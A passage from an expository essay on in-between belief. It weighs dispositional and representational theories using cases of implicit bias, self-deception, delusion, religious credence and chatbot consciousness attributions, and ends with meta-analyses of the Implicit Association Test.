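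Other results provide less evidence that beliefs are structured like sentences. After reading "doctor", people recognise "nurse" as a word faster than an unrelated word such as "tree". This suggests that the mind stores related concepts in a connected network, but a link between two concepts is not a belief. In the sleeper effect, a claim that people reject because of its source can become more convincing to them over time. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it unclear why a disposition would grow stronger when nobody exercises it, but a rubber band can become more brittle in a drawer without anyone stretching it. Something in the rubber must explain that change, and something in the mind must explain the sleeper effect, but neither fact shows what form the underlying structure takes.

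Their most developed example is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants turn knobs and then asked them to tell the next participant that the task was fun. Participants were paid either $1 or $20 to say so, and those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation, the people paid $20 had a good reason to lie, but those paid $1 had lied without one. This conflicted with their belief that they were good people, and they relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

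In Schwitzgebel's story, Geraldine denies that her son smokes marijuana but suspects him when he comes home late. She also deplores the parenting of a friend whose child smokes it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that Geraldine believes both that her son smokes marijuana and that he doesn't, even while she is at work and not thinking about it. On their account, hearing about the friend's child activates both beliefs, and she relieves the discomfort by judging her friend harshly. This explains her harshness, which a list of her dispositions would only record.

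Dissonance is therefore a reason to believe in internal states that have content and can conflict. But it doesn't show whether those states resemble sentences, since a mental map and a visual memory can conflict too. The knob-turning result also relies on ratings. A participant who rated the task as fun might still have groaned at the prospect of another hour of it, in which case only part of the profile would have changed.

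Dissonance and fragmentation are also in some tension. Conflicting beliefs cause discomfort, but people can hold them for years without trying to resolve the conflict. On the theory, these claims are compatible because discomfort arises only when both beliefs are active together. Testing this requires a way to tell whether both are active that doesn't depend on whether the person feels uncomfortable.

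### Information in other forms

Moore and Botterill, who are representationalists themselves, think Juliet believes in equality and also has a state that only certain subsystems of her mind can use. They compare this with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they can't see an object but can still steer around it. They deny that Juliet has two contradictory beliefs, though they accept that explanation for Antonio, who is moved to believe in God in church but is persuaded by the arguments against God's existence in debate.

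They discuss the Juliet who professes that all races are equally beautiful, and they describe her contrary responses as physiological ones that a skin-conductance test might detect. That may be right for a brief feeling of attraction, but Juliet's conscious hiring decisions are as hard to explain this way as by alief.

Moore and Botterill also criticise the dispositional account, using a stronger version of Chisholm's point about Geronimo. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed or pull up the duvet, depending on whether there is a train to catch. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has almost no regular connection with what people want. They conclude that most beliefs have no typical profile beyond a readiness to affirm them when one wants to be informative. In their view, beliefs are information, which people can use in endlessly different ways.

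This understates what Schwitzgebel's profiles contain. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will infer that he didn't die in France, and will be surprised by a plaque in Paris marking the room where he died. These responses depend very little on what the person wants. But Moore and Botterill are right that such a profile would be hard to write out without first knowing what the belief is about. The belief's content seems to explain why the inference and the surprise belong together, while dispositionalism has to take that connection for granted.

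Moore and Botterill's own account gives little support to the idea that beliefs are stored as sentences. We can recognise a friend's face even though any description we gave would fit many other people, and we know what coffee smells like but can't put the smell into words. Moore and Botterill conclude that the mind stores beliefs in many formats, including images, smells and maps. If so, we might learn that Juliet has stored something about race without learning which proposition, if any, it represents. Her bias might consist partly of remembered faces and scenes that no single sentence sums up.

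### Fragments without stored representations

Some philosophers accept fragmentation without claiming that the mind stores anything like a sentence. Robert Stalnaker, for instance, represents a person's beliefs as the set of possible situations that fit how the person takes things to be. The person believes P if P is true in every situation in the set.

Lewis's beliefs about Princeton show why such a theory needs fragments. No possible town fits all three beliefs, so a single set of situations would be empty. Every proposition is trivially true throughout an empty set, so Lewis would count as believing everything, including that Princeton is on the moon. Using two or more sets avoids this. The street and the railway might be parallel throughout one set and run in different directions throughout another. Each set describes how Lewis was disposed to think and act for certain purposes.

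Egan (2021) argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that this approach suits cases in which information is available to people for some purposes but not for others. For Ben, we could list the purposes. The information that the bridge is closed is available to him when his wife asks about it, but not when he chooses a road or plans an errand. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo defend a similar theory based on access to information.

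Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that these theories restate the data without explaining them. If a fragment is only a pattern in Ben's behaviour, saying that he has the fragment doesn't explain the behaviour. They acknowledge that the theories partly serve different aims. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, goes further and argues that talk of fragments makes a theory of belief neither more accurate nor more explanatory.

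The charge is fair if a theory adds a new fragment whenever someone behaves inconsistently. But a theory that doesn't posit stored representations can still make predictions if it specifies which purposes share a fragment. Suppose it puts Ben's driving and his errand planning in the same fragment. Then reminding him of the closure as he plans his errands should also help him take the right road. If he still drove to the bridge, the theory would be wrong.

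Representationalists face a version of the same charge. Bendaña and Mandelbaum identify separate stores partly by the patterns of access they allow. They treat two stores that a person can access only one at a time as equivalent to one store that a person can only partly search. In a footnote, they say they have "absolutely no idea" how to tell whether a failure of access comes from poor searching or from how the mind organises its information. Until someone can tell, the main evidence for their separate stores is also the behaviour that the stores are supposed to explain.

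### Replies to the representationalists

Schwitzgebel asks whether "she believes both" adds anything except confusion to a full description of Juliet. A student who heard only that Juliet believes both P and not-P couldn't tell how she would mark an essay or vote in a debate. It would help to know which belief guides her in which situations, but that information would be just as useful without the claim that she believes both. Similarly, if Villia is honest except about her dating life, we wouldn't normally just call her both an honest person and a dishonest one.

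Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the statement does add something, because it tells us what data structures are in Juliet's mind. This answers the objection if we have evidence of those structures. It doesn't help someone who knows Juliet only from class, because they would be inferring the two representations from her conflicting behaviour.

Schwitzgebel's more ambitious reply concerns the structures themselves. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, he argues against what he calls industrial-strength representationalism, which consists of four claims.

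- **Presence:** believing P normally requires a representation with the content P.
- **Discreteness:** apart from brief or rare exceptions, a representation is either in the mind or not.
- **Kinematics:** rational actions and inferences result from beliefs and desires interacting because of their contents.
- **Specificity:** each action or inference involves particular representations and not other, closely related ones.

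Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, and that there are at least three cheap bottles in the usual place. If such descriptions vary in nine ways, such as brand, number and location, with ten options for each, there are a billion of them. The fourth claim implies that there must be a fact about exactly which of these representations got her off the couch. Schwitzgebel calls this the problem of causal specification and thinks there need not be such a fact. Many descriptions of Cynthia's belief are reasonable, just as historians can describe the causes of the First World War in more or less detail without any one sentence being the only correct one.

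A representationalist could insist that there is such a fact, even if it is hard to discover. When a computer looks up an address, it retrieves one record and not another, whatever its user would say. Whether human memory works like this is an empirical question, and Cynthia's case doesn't settle it. But the case does show that it is a strong claim to say Juliet's bias comes from a stored representation that black people are less intelligent, because the content might instead be that black students are less well prepared, or that clever people look a certain way. Each could lead to the same surprise at a good essay.

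People can't plausibly have stored everything they believe. To take an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, you had probably never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, but you would have said at once that he wasn't. Representationalists call such beliefs tacit and say that we can easily derive them from what we have stored. Schwitzgebel objects that this counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but most people don't seem to believe it until they do the sum.

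Contradictory beliefs make this problem worse. In standard logic, any proposition follows from a contradiction, so if Juliet had stored both P and not-P, she might tacitly believe everything. Fragmentation can avoid this result, because she would never use both representations as premises in the same inference. But then only what follows from a single fragment could count as a tacit belief. That restriction is reasonable, but it makes what she believes depend even more on where the boundaries between fragments lie.

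### Evidence that could favour either account

The most useful experiments would change one of a person's responses and test which others change with it. Suppose training removed Juliet's bias in marking. If one stored representation had produced all her biased responses, her hiring decisions and her conversations with cashiers should become less biased too. If they stayed the same, each response might have its own source. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that she had other copies of the representation, so they would need to predict before the experiment where the copies are. Their theory would gain support if the boundaries between fragments found in one experiment predicted which responses changed together in another.

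Evidence about whether beliefs change in steps would also help. The industrial-strength view suggests that a person gains or loses a representation fairly abruptly, although access to it may fade gradually. Evidence that a group of responses appeared or disappeared together would favour that view. If people typically acquired and lost the responses one at a time, discrete representations would be less plausible. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* predicts a messy result and compares the mind with deep-learning systems, whose internal workings are very hard to interpret.

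Even clear evidence of stored representations wouldn't directly refute dispositionalism. Schwitzgebel accepts that such representations might explain people's dispositions, but he holds that the dispositions are what make them believers. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he also argues that representationalists face a dilemma. If they say that a person has stored P whenever they have the right dispositions, they agree with him in different words. If they make a specific claim about how the mind works, they risk being wrong, and the claim matters less to people who want to know what a friend or colleague thinks.

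Some philosophers reject both accounts. *Lack of Attitude*, a chapter in *The Nature of Belief* (edited by Jonathan Lewis-Jong and Schwitzgebel, Oxford University Press, 2026), argues that belief attributions are useful, idealised models of a person's unconscious dispositions and don't describe lasting states of mind. It compares them with descriptions of character. If this is right, "Juliet believes in equality" and "Juliet thinks black students are less able" could both be helpful models for different purposes, and we wouldn't need to find two conflicting states in her mind.

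In a comment on *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel allows that if Mandelbaum's account of the mind's architecture turned out to be perfect, scientists would have a stronger reason to use "belief" for the stored representations. This would weaken Schwitzgebel's case for using the word for the pattern of dispositions, though perhaps not defeat it.

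## Emotional reactions, self-deception, delusion and religious conviction

Anyone who attributes a belief has to decide which of the person's reactions count, whether beliefs are stored representations or patterns of dispositions. Emotional reactions are especially hard to weigh. Kaipeng sincerely says that death is not bad, yet he trembles on the battlefield. His belief is much easier to question than that of a visitor who trembles on the Grand Canyon's glass walkway while sincerely saying that it is safe. Few people would doubt that she believes the floor will hold.

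### Trembling on a glass floor

As with Juliet, Schwitzgebel looks at how far the contrary responses extend. The visitor doesn't conclude that the people further out are about to fall, and she would bet that the glass will hold. Kaipeng, however, makes contrary judgements about particular deaths and acts on them.

The visitor's fear also has an explanation that doesn't depend on what she thinks about the glass. As Gendler notes, she sees a sheer drop but feels firm ground through her feet and sense of balance. This mismatch can make people dizzy even when they are sure the floor is safe, and the engineer who designed it might tremble too. Nothing similar explains why Kaipeng regrets a friend's death.

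It also helps to look at what a person feels afterwards. Gendler borrows Kendall Walton's example of Charles, who shrieks and clutches his chair when a green slime in a horror film seems to come toward him. Charles doesn't leave the cinema thinking he was lucky that the slime stayed on the screen. Similarly, the visitor may be glad to get off the glass, but she won't think she has had a narrow escape, whereas Kaipeng presumably will if he survives the battle.

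We can measure how strongly a reaction counts against a belief by comparing how common it is among people who lack the belief and people who have it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of every 100 people who doubted the floor was safe would tremble on it, as would 40 of every 100 who were certain it was safe. Trembling would then be only twice as likely in a doubter. An observer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a visitor doubted the floor (odds of 1 to 9) should raise this to about 18 per cent (odds of 2 to 9) after seeing her tremble.

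Now suppose she forbids her daughter to follow her because the glass might break. If 60 of every 100 doubters would do this, but only 2 of every 100 people who were certain, doubters are thirty times as likely to do it. The same observer should then put the chance that she doubts the floor at about 77 per cent (odds of 30 to 9).

This calculation treats a reaction as evidence of a belief. On Schwitzgebel's account, reactions are also part of believing, so Kaipeng's regret is one of the ways he fails to match the profile. The two roles are connected, because a reaction common among convinced believers is hardly a serious departure from what is typical of them.

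### Disgust at safe food

Experiments on disgust suggest that such reactions are very common. *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff, 1986) tested two principles that anthropologists had used to describe magical thinking in traditional societies. According to the law of contagion, brief contact can permanently transfer a thing's properties to something else. According to the law of similarity, an image shares the nature of what it represents. The studies included the following tasks.

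- **Fudge:** Participants ate a square piece of good chocolate fudge. The experimenters then offered two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a disc or muffin and the other like dog faeces. Most participants preferred the ordinary shape.
- **Rubber:** Many participants were far less willing to hold rubber imitation vomit in their mouths than a clean, new rubber sink stopper.
- **Juice:** The experimenters put a dead, sterilised cockroach into a glass of each participant's preferred juice and took it out again. Participants then showed a strong aversion to drinking the juice.
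- **Darts:** Participants aimed between the eyes of people in photographs. They were less accurate when the photograph showed someone admired, such as John F. Kennedy, than when it showed someone like Adolf Hitler.
- **Labels:** As in the follow-up with the "not poison" label, participants watched sugar go into two bottles and then labelled them, but here one label said "sodium cyanide, poison". The experimenter stirred some powder from each into water and asked them to rate their willingness to take a sip, and then to take one. Many were reluctant to drink from the glass with the "cyanide", and there was a significant preference for the other.

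Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff found evidence of magical thinking in all 50 participants, though not everyone necessarily avoided every item. Nemeroff and Rozin later reported, in a chapter of Rosengren, Johnson and Harris's *Imagining the Impossible* (2000), that participants in the label study called their feelings unfounded because they knew that both glasses contained only sugar. Rozin, Markwith and Ross, who ran the follow-up, also confirmed the effect of the original poison label in *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* (1990).

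These participants had seen where the sugar came from and had chosen the labels themselves, so it would be strange to say that they didn't believe it was sugar. If so many people who believe something is harmless are still reluctant to swallow it, then reluctance alone is weak evidence of what a person believes.

The reluctance also seems to have less influence on decisions about money. In *Head versus heart*, Rozin, Grant and colleagues (2007) gave students at the University of Pennsylvania and volunteers from Philadelphia's jury pool questionnaires describing unpleasant but harmless contacts with objects. Some people rated how they would feel, and others said how much they would pay to avoid the contact. People were substantially less likely to acknowledge a magical effect when they answered in money. Perhaps they relied on what they believed when acting on a feeling would have cost them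 money. But nobody had to pay, so some of them may just have been embarrassed to put a price on a feeling they considered silly.

### Emotions that persist against judgement

Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists even though the person judges it doesn't fit the situation. The term comes from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson. A standard example is fear of flying in someone who knows flying is safe. The visitor's fear on the walkway is another.

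Such emotions are a problem for judgementalism, the theory that emotions are or include judgements. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum are its best-known defenders.

1. To fear the floor is, at least in part, to judge that it is dangerous.
2. The visitor fears the floor.
3. She also judges that it is not dangerous.
4. So she makes two contradictory judgements.

A judgementalist can accept this conclusion, since people do sometimes contradict themselves. The usual explanation is that contradictory beliefs survive because the person never considers them together, but the visitor is fully aware of both her fear and her reasons for thinking the floor safe. She claims only that the floor is safe, so she isn't tempted to give up a claim. She seems much less confused than someone who sincerely says both that the floor is dangerous and that it isn't.

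Other philosophers compare emotions to perceptions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we measure them. Similarly, the floor might still seem dangerous to the visitor whatever she knows about it, which would explain why knowledge doesn't remove the fear. Bennett Helm and others object that seeing an illusion isn't irrational, whereas fearing something we know to be harmless does seem irrational. The objection has more force for a fear that keeps someone from ever visiting family abroad than for a few minutes of vertigo.

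If judgementalism were true, every recalcitrant emotion would involve a contrary judgement, and the visitor would be divided in much the same way as Kaipeng. Rejecting the theory allows us to treat the two cases differently, but emotions are still relevant to belief. Some depend much more than others on a particular view of the facts. The sight of a drop is enough to cause vertigo, but it is hard to see how Kaipeng could regret a death for his friend's own sake without regarding it as bad for his friend.

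### A mother's denials

Geraldine sincerely tells her friends that her teenage son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she worries that he does and sees through his excuses when he comes home late. Unlike the visitor on the walkway, she badly wants what she says to be true. This makes her a likely case of self-deception, in which a person's wishes help them keep a view despite evidence that would otherwise persuade them to drop it.

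If deceiving oneself were just like deceiving someone else, Geraldine would have to believe that her son smokes marijuana and also get herself to believe that he doesn't. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible, and Schwitzgebel observes that they divide into roughly the same camps as they do over Juliet. Kent Bach, for example, distinguishes what self-deceived people think from what they believe, and holds that they believe what they avoid thinking about. Schwitzgebel prefers an approach like Eric Funkhouser's, which treats self-deception as close to in-between believing.

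Gendler describes a more extreme case, a mother who believes that her child has committed a terrible crime but represents the situation, even to herself, as if she believed the opposite. Gendler has elsewhere compared self-deception to pretence. To pretend that P is to act or think as if P were true, for some purpose, without taking P to be true. An actor playing a king knows that he is pretending and will say so if asked, but the self-deceived mother can't say so because she doesn't recognise her own pretence. The mother also differs from the visitor on the walkway, who readily admits to the belief that her behaviour doesn't fit.

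Geraldine's worry is not enough to show that she believes her son smokes marijuana. People often worry about things they think unlikely, such as a serious illness or a fire at home. Her worry does suggest that she regards his smoking as a real possibility, which conflicts with her confident denials. Anger would be stronger evidence, because if she were angry with him for smoking, and not just for coming home late, she would be taking it for granted that he had done it.

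What she avoids would also matter. Suppose she tidies her son's whole room except for one drawer. If she were sure there was nothing to find, her only reason to skip it would be to respect his privacy. If she opens his other drawers without hesitation, privacy doesn't explain why she skips this one, and she seems to be avoiding it because she suspects what is inside and doesn't want to confirm it.

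Geraldine's wish explains why her denials persist, but the rest of her responses are still relevant. Stingy Joe hides his beer from guests but is otherwise just like anyone who believes there is beer in the fridge. Geraldine has no such settled view, even when she is alone. She dismisses the idea in the afternoon and waits anxiously at the window in the evening. Her husband would not know what to expect from her if he were told either "she believes he smokes" or "she believes he doesn't".

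### The impostor in the house

People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. They may insist on this for months, but often they neither search for the missing person nor grieve. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, imagines a woman who says that an impostor has replaced her kidnapped spouse, but who doesn't call the police and calmly shares a bed with the supposed impostor.

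Tumulty is responding to Lisa Bortolotti, who defends the opposing view that most delusions are beliefs. According to Tumulty, Bortolotti points out that people without any diagnosis also hold inconsistent views, ignore evidence and fail to act on what they say. Since we call their irrational states beliefs, she concludes, we should also call delusions beliefs when they are irrational in the same ways.

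Tumulty accepts the comparison but thinks it can support a different conclusion, that perhaps neither the patient nor the irrational person without a diagnosis fully believes what they say. Bortolotti objects that anyone who denies that delusions are beliefs has to explain what else they are. Tumulty replies that someone can fail to carry the tune of "Tea for Two" without singing some other song. Likewise, the woman may be a poor match for the profile for believing that her husband is an impostor, but no better a match for the profile for imagining it or for any other attitude. She may not even have a definite attitude to exactly that proposition.

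Bortolotti's view explains why we can partly understand deluded people, and why cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps patients examine their ways of thinking, benefits some of them. But a partial profile would explain both facts equally well. We understand the patient to the extent that she resembles a believer, and therapy might help her see that she has little reason to keep the dispositions she has. Bortolotti also objects, on practical grounds, that degrees of believing make it harder to say whether someone acted intentionally. Tumulty answers that if we need a simple rule for that purpose, we can decide to count all in-between cases as belief, or none of them.

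A defender of the belief view could also offer excuses for the patient's inaction. Some psychiatric conditions reduce motivation in general, and a patient may expect the police to laugh at her. We can test the first excuse against her other behaviour. If she searches the house for lost keys but makes no effort to find her lost husband, a general lack of motivation doesn't explain the difference. Some patients do act on the delusion, and a few have attacked the supposed impostor. These patients match the profile much better, so the same verdict may not apply to everyone with the diagnosis.

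The missing grief is harder to interpret. According to a widely accepted explanation, Capgras patients recognise a familiar face but don't have the usual emotional response to it, which makes the person seem like a stranger. Damage to a woman's emotional responses to her husband might also explain why she doesn't grieve for him, but it wouldn't explain why she never asks where he is.

Tumulty suggests looking at how people respond when someone challenges them. Suppose a man treats a pattern of lamps as evidence that his wife is unfaithful. When others object, he replies that the government uses the lamps to communicate with him. This is a poor defence, but by giving it he treats his claim as needing support, as believers normally do. Someone who ignores every objection gives us less reason to expect the claim to guide their later behaviour.

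A 1993 study by Alec Buchanan and colleagues, which Tumulty cites, gives some idea of how often each response occurs. Interviewers gave patients information that might count against their delusions. Among patients who sometimes acted on their delusions, 9 of 33 (27 per cent) ignored the information and 12 (36 per cent) became less or more convinced, at least during the interview. Among patients who did not act on their delusions, 45 of 56 (80 per cent) ignored it and 8 (14 per cent) changed how convinced they were. Only one patient, from the group that sometimes acted, explained the information in a way that fitted the delusion.

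So the patients whose delusions influenced their actions were also more likely to respond to counter-evidence. We would expect this if some patients matched the profile of a believer better than others in several respects at once. But a patient might ignore an interviewer's counter-evidence because they are tired or suspicious, and these figures cover delusions in general, not Capgras in particular.

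### Religious conviction

Religious conviction can also influence a person's life unevenly, without any suggestion of illness. Schwitzgebel discusses two of Fred Sommers's examples, a theist whose faith doesn't affect daily life and an atheist who prays in a foxhole. Schwitzgebel thinks the praying atheist probably comes at least close to accepting that God exists. The theist may resemble the father who says that family matters more than work, since both need effort to live by what they judge to be true.

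Neil Van Leeuwen offers a different explanation in *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014). He uses "religious credence" to mean an attitude rather than a degree of confidence, and argues that this attitude typically lacks three features of factual belief.

- **Independence from setting:** A factual belief guides people wherever they are. Someone who believes that a cup is hot will handle it carefully at home, at work or on stage.
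- **Governance of other thinking:** Factual beliefs remain in force even when people imagine something else. Children who pretend that mud is a pie still rely on their belief that it is mud, and don't eat it.
- **Vulnerability to evidence:** People tend to lose a factual belief, whether they want to or not, when they meet clear evidence against it.

Van Leeuwen argues that religious credence guides people mainly in religious settings and resists ordinary evidence. In these respects it resembles imagining a story, but people treat religious credence, unlike fiction, as part of who they are and feel they ought to live by it. To use Tumulty's comparison, Van Leeuwen thinks religious people are singing a different song, and may be singing it well. A churchgoer whose faith doesn't affect what they do on Monday may still be doing everything religious credence requires.

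Neil Levy replies in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017) that context sensitivity doesn't distinguish religious beliefs from factual ones. People also fail to use many ordinary beliefs outside the settings that bring them to mind. Religious ideas may be especially difficult to use because they often conflict with intuitive expectations. It takes effort to remember, for example, that a God can listen to every prayer at once. If so, a person can have an ordinary factual belief about God and still often fail to reason from it.

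Ben's case supports Levy, since his information about the bridge is as factual as any, yet it often fails to guide him. But Ben is embarrassed when he sees the barrier and tries to do better. Levy's explanation would fit a churchgoer less well if she felt no such embarrassment on noticing that her faith had played no part in a business decision, and better if a reminder was enough to make her reconsider it. Van Leeuwen could answer that the reminder had put her back into a religious frame of mind, so this test might not settle the dispute. Some people's faith also clearly guides them everywhere, including in decisions about medical treatment or where to live, and a single account of religious conviction may not fit both them and the churchgoer well.

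Another possibility is that some religious people accept what they don't believe. On L. Jonathan Cohen's account, to accept P is to adopt a policy of using P as a premise when reasoning, in some or all contexts, without necessarily judging that P is true. Acceptance is voluntary and can have practical reasons, whereas we can't normally make ourselves believe something just because it would be useful. An engineer can accept Newton's mechanics because it is accurate enough for designing a bridge, while knowing that it isn't strictly true. Someone might similarly decide to live as if God existed. If she said "God exists" without judging it true, her statement would not be a sincere report in the sense used for Juliet. Yet she might act more like a believer than the churchgoer who sincerely judges that God exists.

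### Users who say that a chatbot is conscious

The same distinctions apply to people who say that a chatbot such as ChatGPT is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experiences. In recent surveys, a majority of participants said this, although most experts see little or no evidence for it. Peters (2026) argues in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that this statement can express at least ten different attitudes. Five of them illustrate how people can say that a chatbot is conscious without believing it.

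| Attitude | Does the speaker judge that the chatbot is conscious? | Does the speaker rely on this in making decisions? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | No | No | A company advertises a chatbot that "cares", but states elsewhere that it isn't sentient |
| Imaginative affirmation | Only in imagination | No | A user enjoys talking to a companion chatbot as one might enjoy a cartoon character |
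| Acceptance | No | Yes | Someone treats chatbots as conscious as a precaution, in case they are |
| In-between belief | Yes | Only in part | A user sincerely says that the chatbot is conscious, but has contrary automatic responses |
| Full belief | Yes | Yes | A newcomer who knows little about AI finds consciousness the best explanation of a humanlike conversation |

Peters argues for the in-between category with a hypothetical case. A user sincerely claims to believe that chatbots are conscious and reasons accordingly. But on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words or images, the user readily links chatbots with words like "unaware" and "insentient". Peters concludes that the user's commitment is too poorly integrated to count as full belief. It is not known how many real users are like this, because studies of the question have so far relied on self-reports.

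A quick association is weak evidence of a divided belief. The user may link the words because they have often heard people call chatbots unaware, even though they think those people are wrong. Schwitzgebel similarly doubts that a biased result on such a test would be enough by itself to call someone racist in the way Juliet appears to be.

A wider pattern would make a better case. Suppose a user says her chatbot has feelings and defends this in arguments. Yet she insults it without guilt, never wonders whether it minds repetitive work, and feels nothing when the company announces it will shut the chatbot down. She might have other beliefs that explain this, such as that chatbots enjoy repetition or don't mind insults. If she doesn't, she lacks much of what we would expect from someone who believed it had feelings.

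Peters mentions users with the opposite mismatch, who sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious but feel guilty after insulting one. The guilt alone would be like the visitor's trembling on the glass floor, since a humanlike reply could trigger it in someone who was sure nobody was hurt. But if the user also apologised when nobody was watching, avoided giving the chatbot unpleasant tasks and worried about what would happen to it when she cancelled her subscription, her denial would no longer be good evidence of what she believed.

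## Experiments on people's words, reactions and attributions of belief

Psychologists have tested, mostly in research on prejudice, how well people's statements and automatic reactions each predict their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who holds that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home but may still automatically associate women with the home. Psychologists call such an automatic response an implicit attitude, and a stated view like Frank's an explicit attitude.

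### How the Implicit Association Test produces a score

The most widely used measure of implicit attitudes is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the version about race, faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts them as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, white faces and pleasant words share a key, and black faces and unpleasant words share the other. In another, the pairings are reversed. Researchers infer the strength of a person's associations from the difference in speed between the rounds (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*).

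The usual scoring method divides this difference by the standard deviation of the person's response times, which measures how much those times vary. Suppose someone takes 700 milliseconds on average when white faces go with pleasant words and 820 when black faces do, and the standard deviation is 300. The score is 120 ÷ 300, or 0.4, which indicates a preference for white people.

This score is relative, so it doesn't show whether the person feels warmly toward white people or coldly toward black people. It also doesn't correspond to any particular proposition. Someone could link black faces with unpleasant words without thinking that black people are less intelligent. Other versions of the test use words for traits instead, and these come closer to measuring what is at issue in Juliet's case.

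### How well words and reactions predict conduct

Researchers usually report the link between a test and behaviour as a correlation, which is 0 when the two have no linear relationship and 1 when one perfectly predicts the other. In *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (IAT), published in 2009, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues pooled the early studies and found that IAT scores predicted behaviour between black and white people better than self-reports did. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) give the average correlations as .24 for the IAT and .12 for self-reports.

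That advantage largely disappeared when Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues analysed a larger set of results from 86 samples in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013). The average correlation with discriminatory behaviour was .14 for the IAT and .12 for explicit measures. Kurdi and colleagues put the number of participants at 5,433. The total in Oswald and colleagues' tables is 17,470, but it seems to count some people more than once. How well the IAT predicted behaviour varied with the kind of response.

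| Response | Example | Samples | Correlation with IAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal behaviour | Choosing a partner for a task | 6 | .14 |
| Judgements of people | Rating someone's academic ability | 46 | .13 |
| Political preferences | Opposing affirmative action | 9 | .13 |
| Subtle behaviour | Posture during a conversation | 21 | .07 |
| Response times | Reacting quickly to images of people | 5 | .19 |
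| Brain activity | Brain scans while viewing faces | 8 | .42 |

The correlation between automatic reactions and behaviour that people barely control, such as posture, was the weakest in the table, and its margin of error included zero. Many psychologists had expected automatic reactions to matter most for this kind of behaviour. The high correlation for brain activity comes from a few small samples, and it concerns brain responses rather than conduct.

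Kurdi and colleagues later pooled 217 research reports with 36,071 participants, covering prejudice about gender, age and other characteristics as well as race. The average correlation between implicit measures and behaviour was only .10. Implicit and explicit measures each predicted behaviour independently of the other, and to a similar degree (.14 and .11 on a standardised scale, after allowing for measurement error).

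Correlations in this field vary widely around the average of .10, and Kurdi and colleagues estimated that most should lie between −.14 and .32. The average was .37 in the 13 studies with the most favourable designs, where for instance the test and the behaviour concerned closely related things, and .02 in the six with the least favourable designs. The .37 may be too high, because the researchers selected those 13 studies using features they had already found to go with stronger results. Most studies were also too small to be informative, with a median of 40 participants.

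Explicit measures predicted controllable behaviour better than uncontrollable behaviour, but implicit measures predicted both about equally well. The second result is a problem for any simple division in which people's stated views guide their deliberate choices and their automatic reactions guide the rest. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggested such a division when they assigned Juliet's speech and planning to one fragment of her mind and her quick reactions to another.

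Statements also predict behaviour weakly outside research on prejudice. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, report that stated beliefs and behaviour have an average correlation of .17 across all areas, .11 for health and .07 for the environment. They argue that a belief affects behaviour only if the person infers from it what to do. Someone may sincerely say that vaccines save lives without drawing any conclusion about getting vaccinated. Circumstances matter too, since a person who believes in vaccines may have no clinic nearby.

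So a weak correlation doesn't show that people lack the beliefs they express. Like Geronimo, they may have other beliefs and desires that explain what they do, and a correlation across thousands of people doesn't distinguish these cases from ones where the belief is missing.

In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel warns psychologists that questionnaires record what people say and can miss how they live. If believing that your children's happiness matters more than their grades includes treating them accordingly, ticking a box is poor evidence that you believe it. An Implicit Association Test would also measure only one narrow response. Observing how parents react to a bad school report and what they praise at dinner would be better.

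### What a weak correlation says about one person

Suppose IAT scores and discriminatory behaviour both follow a bell curve. With a correlation of .10, about 53 of every 100 people with above-average scores would also discriminate more than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Even with a correlation of .37, the figure would be only about 62. A university that used the test to decide which professors should mark essays would make almost as many mistakes as if it chose by tossing a coin.

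A person's score also varies a lot from one test to the next. *Defund implicit bias research* (2020), a blog post critical of the field, cites a correlation of .4 between two tests taken within a few hours, and of .22 to .30 between tests taken within a few days. If Juliet took the test on Monday, her score would poorly predict even her score on Thursday.

Automatic reactions could still have a large effect on what people do even if the correlation is weak, because a correlation measures only whether differences between people go together. If every professor in a department had the same bias as Juliet and marked black students down by the same amount, the bias could be lowering every black student's marks, but bias and marking would not correlate because the professors would not differ in either.

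Many studies also observe only one or two acts, such as how far someone sits from a black person. A single act depends on many passing influences, whereas a disposition shows itself over many occasions. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that small effects can matter to society when they affect many people, or the same person repeatedly. Oswald and colleagues reply in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the societal significance of these effects is unknown and that the scores are poor predictors however one analyses the data. Both points may be right, because a slight bias in each of a thousand marks could do real harm even if the test is bad at identifying which markers are biased.

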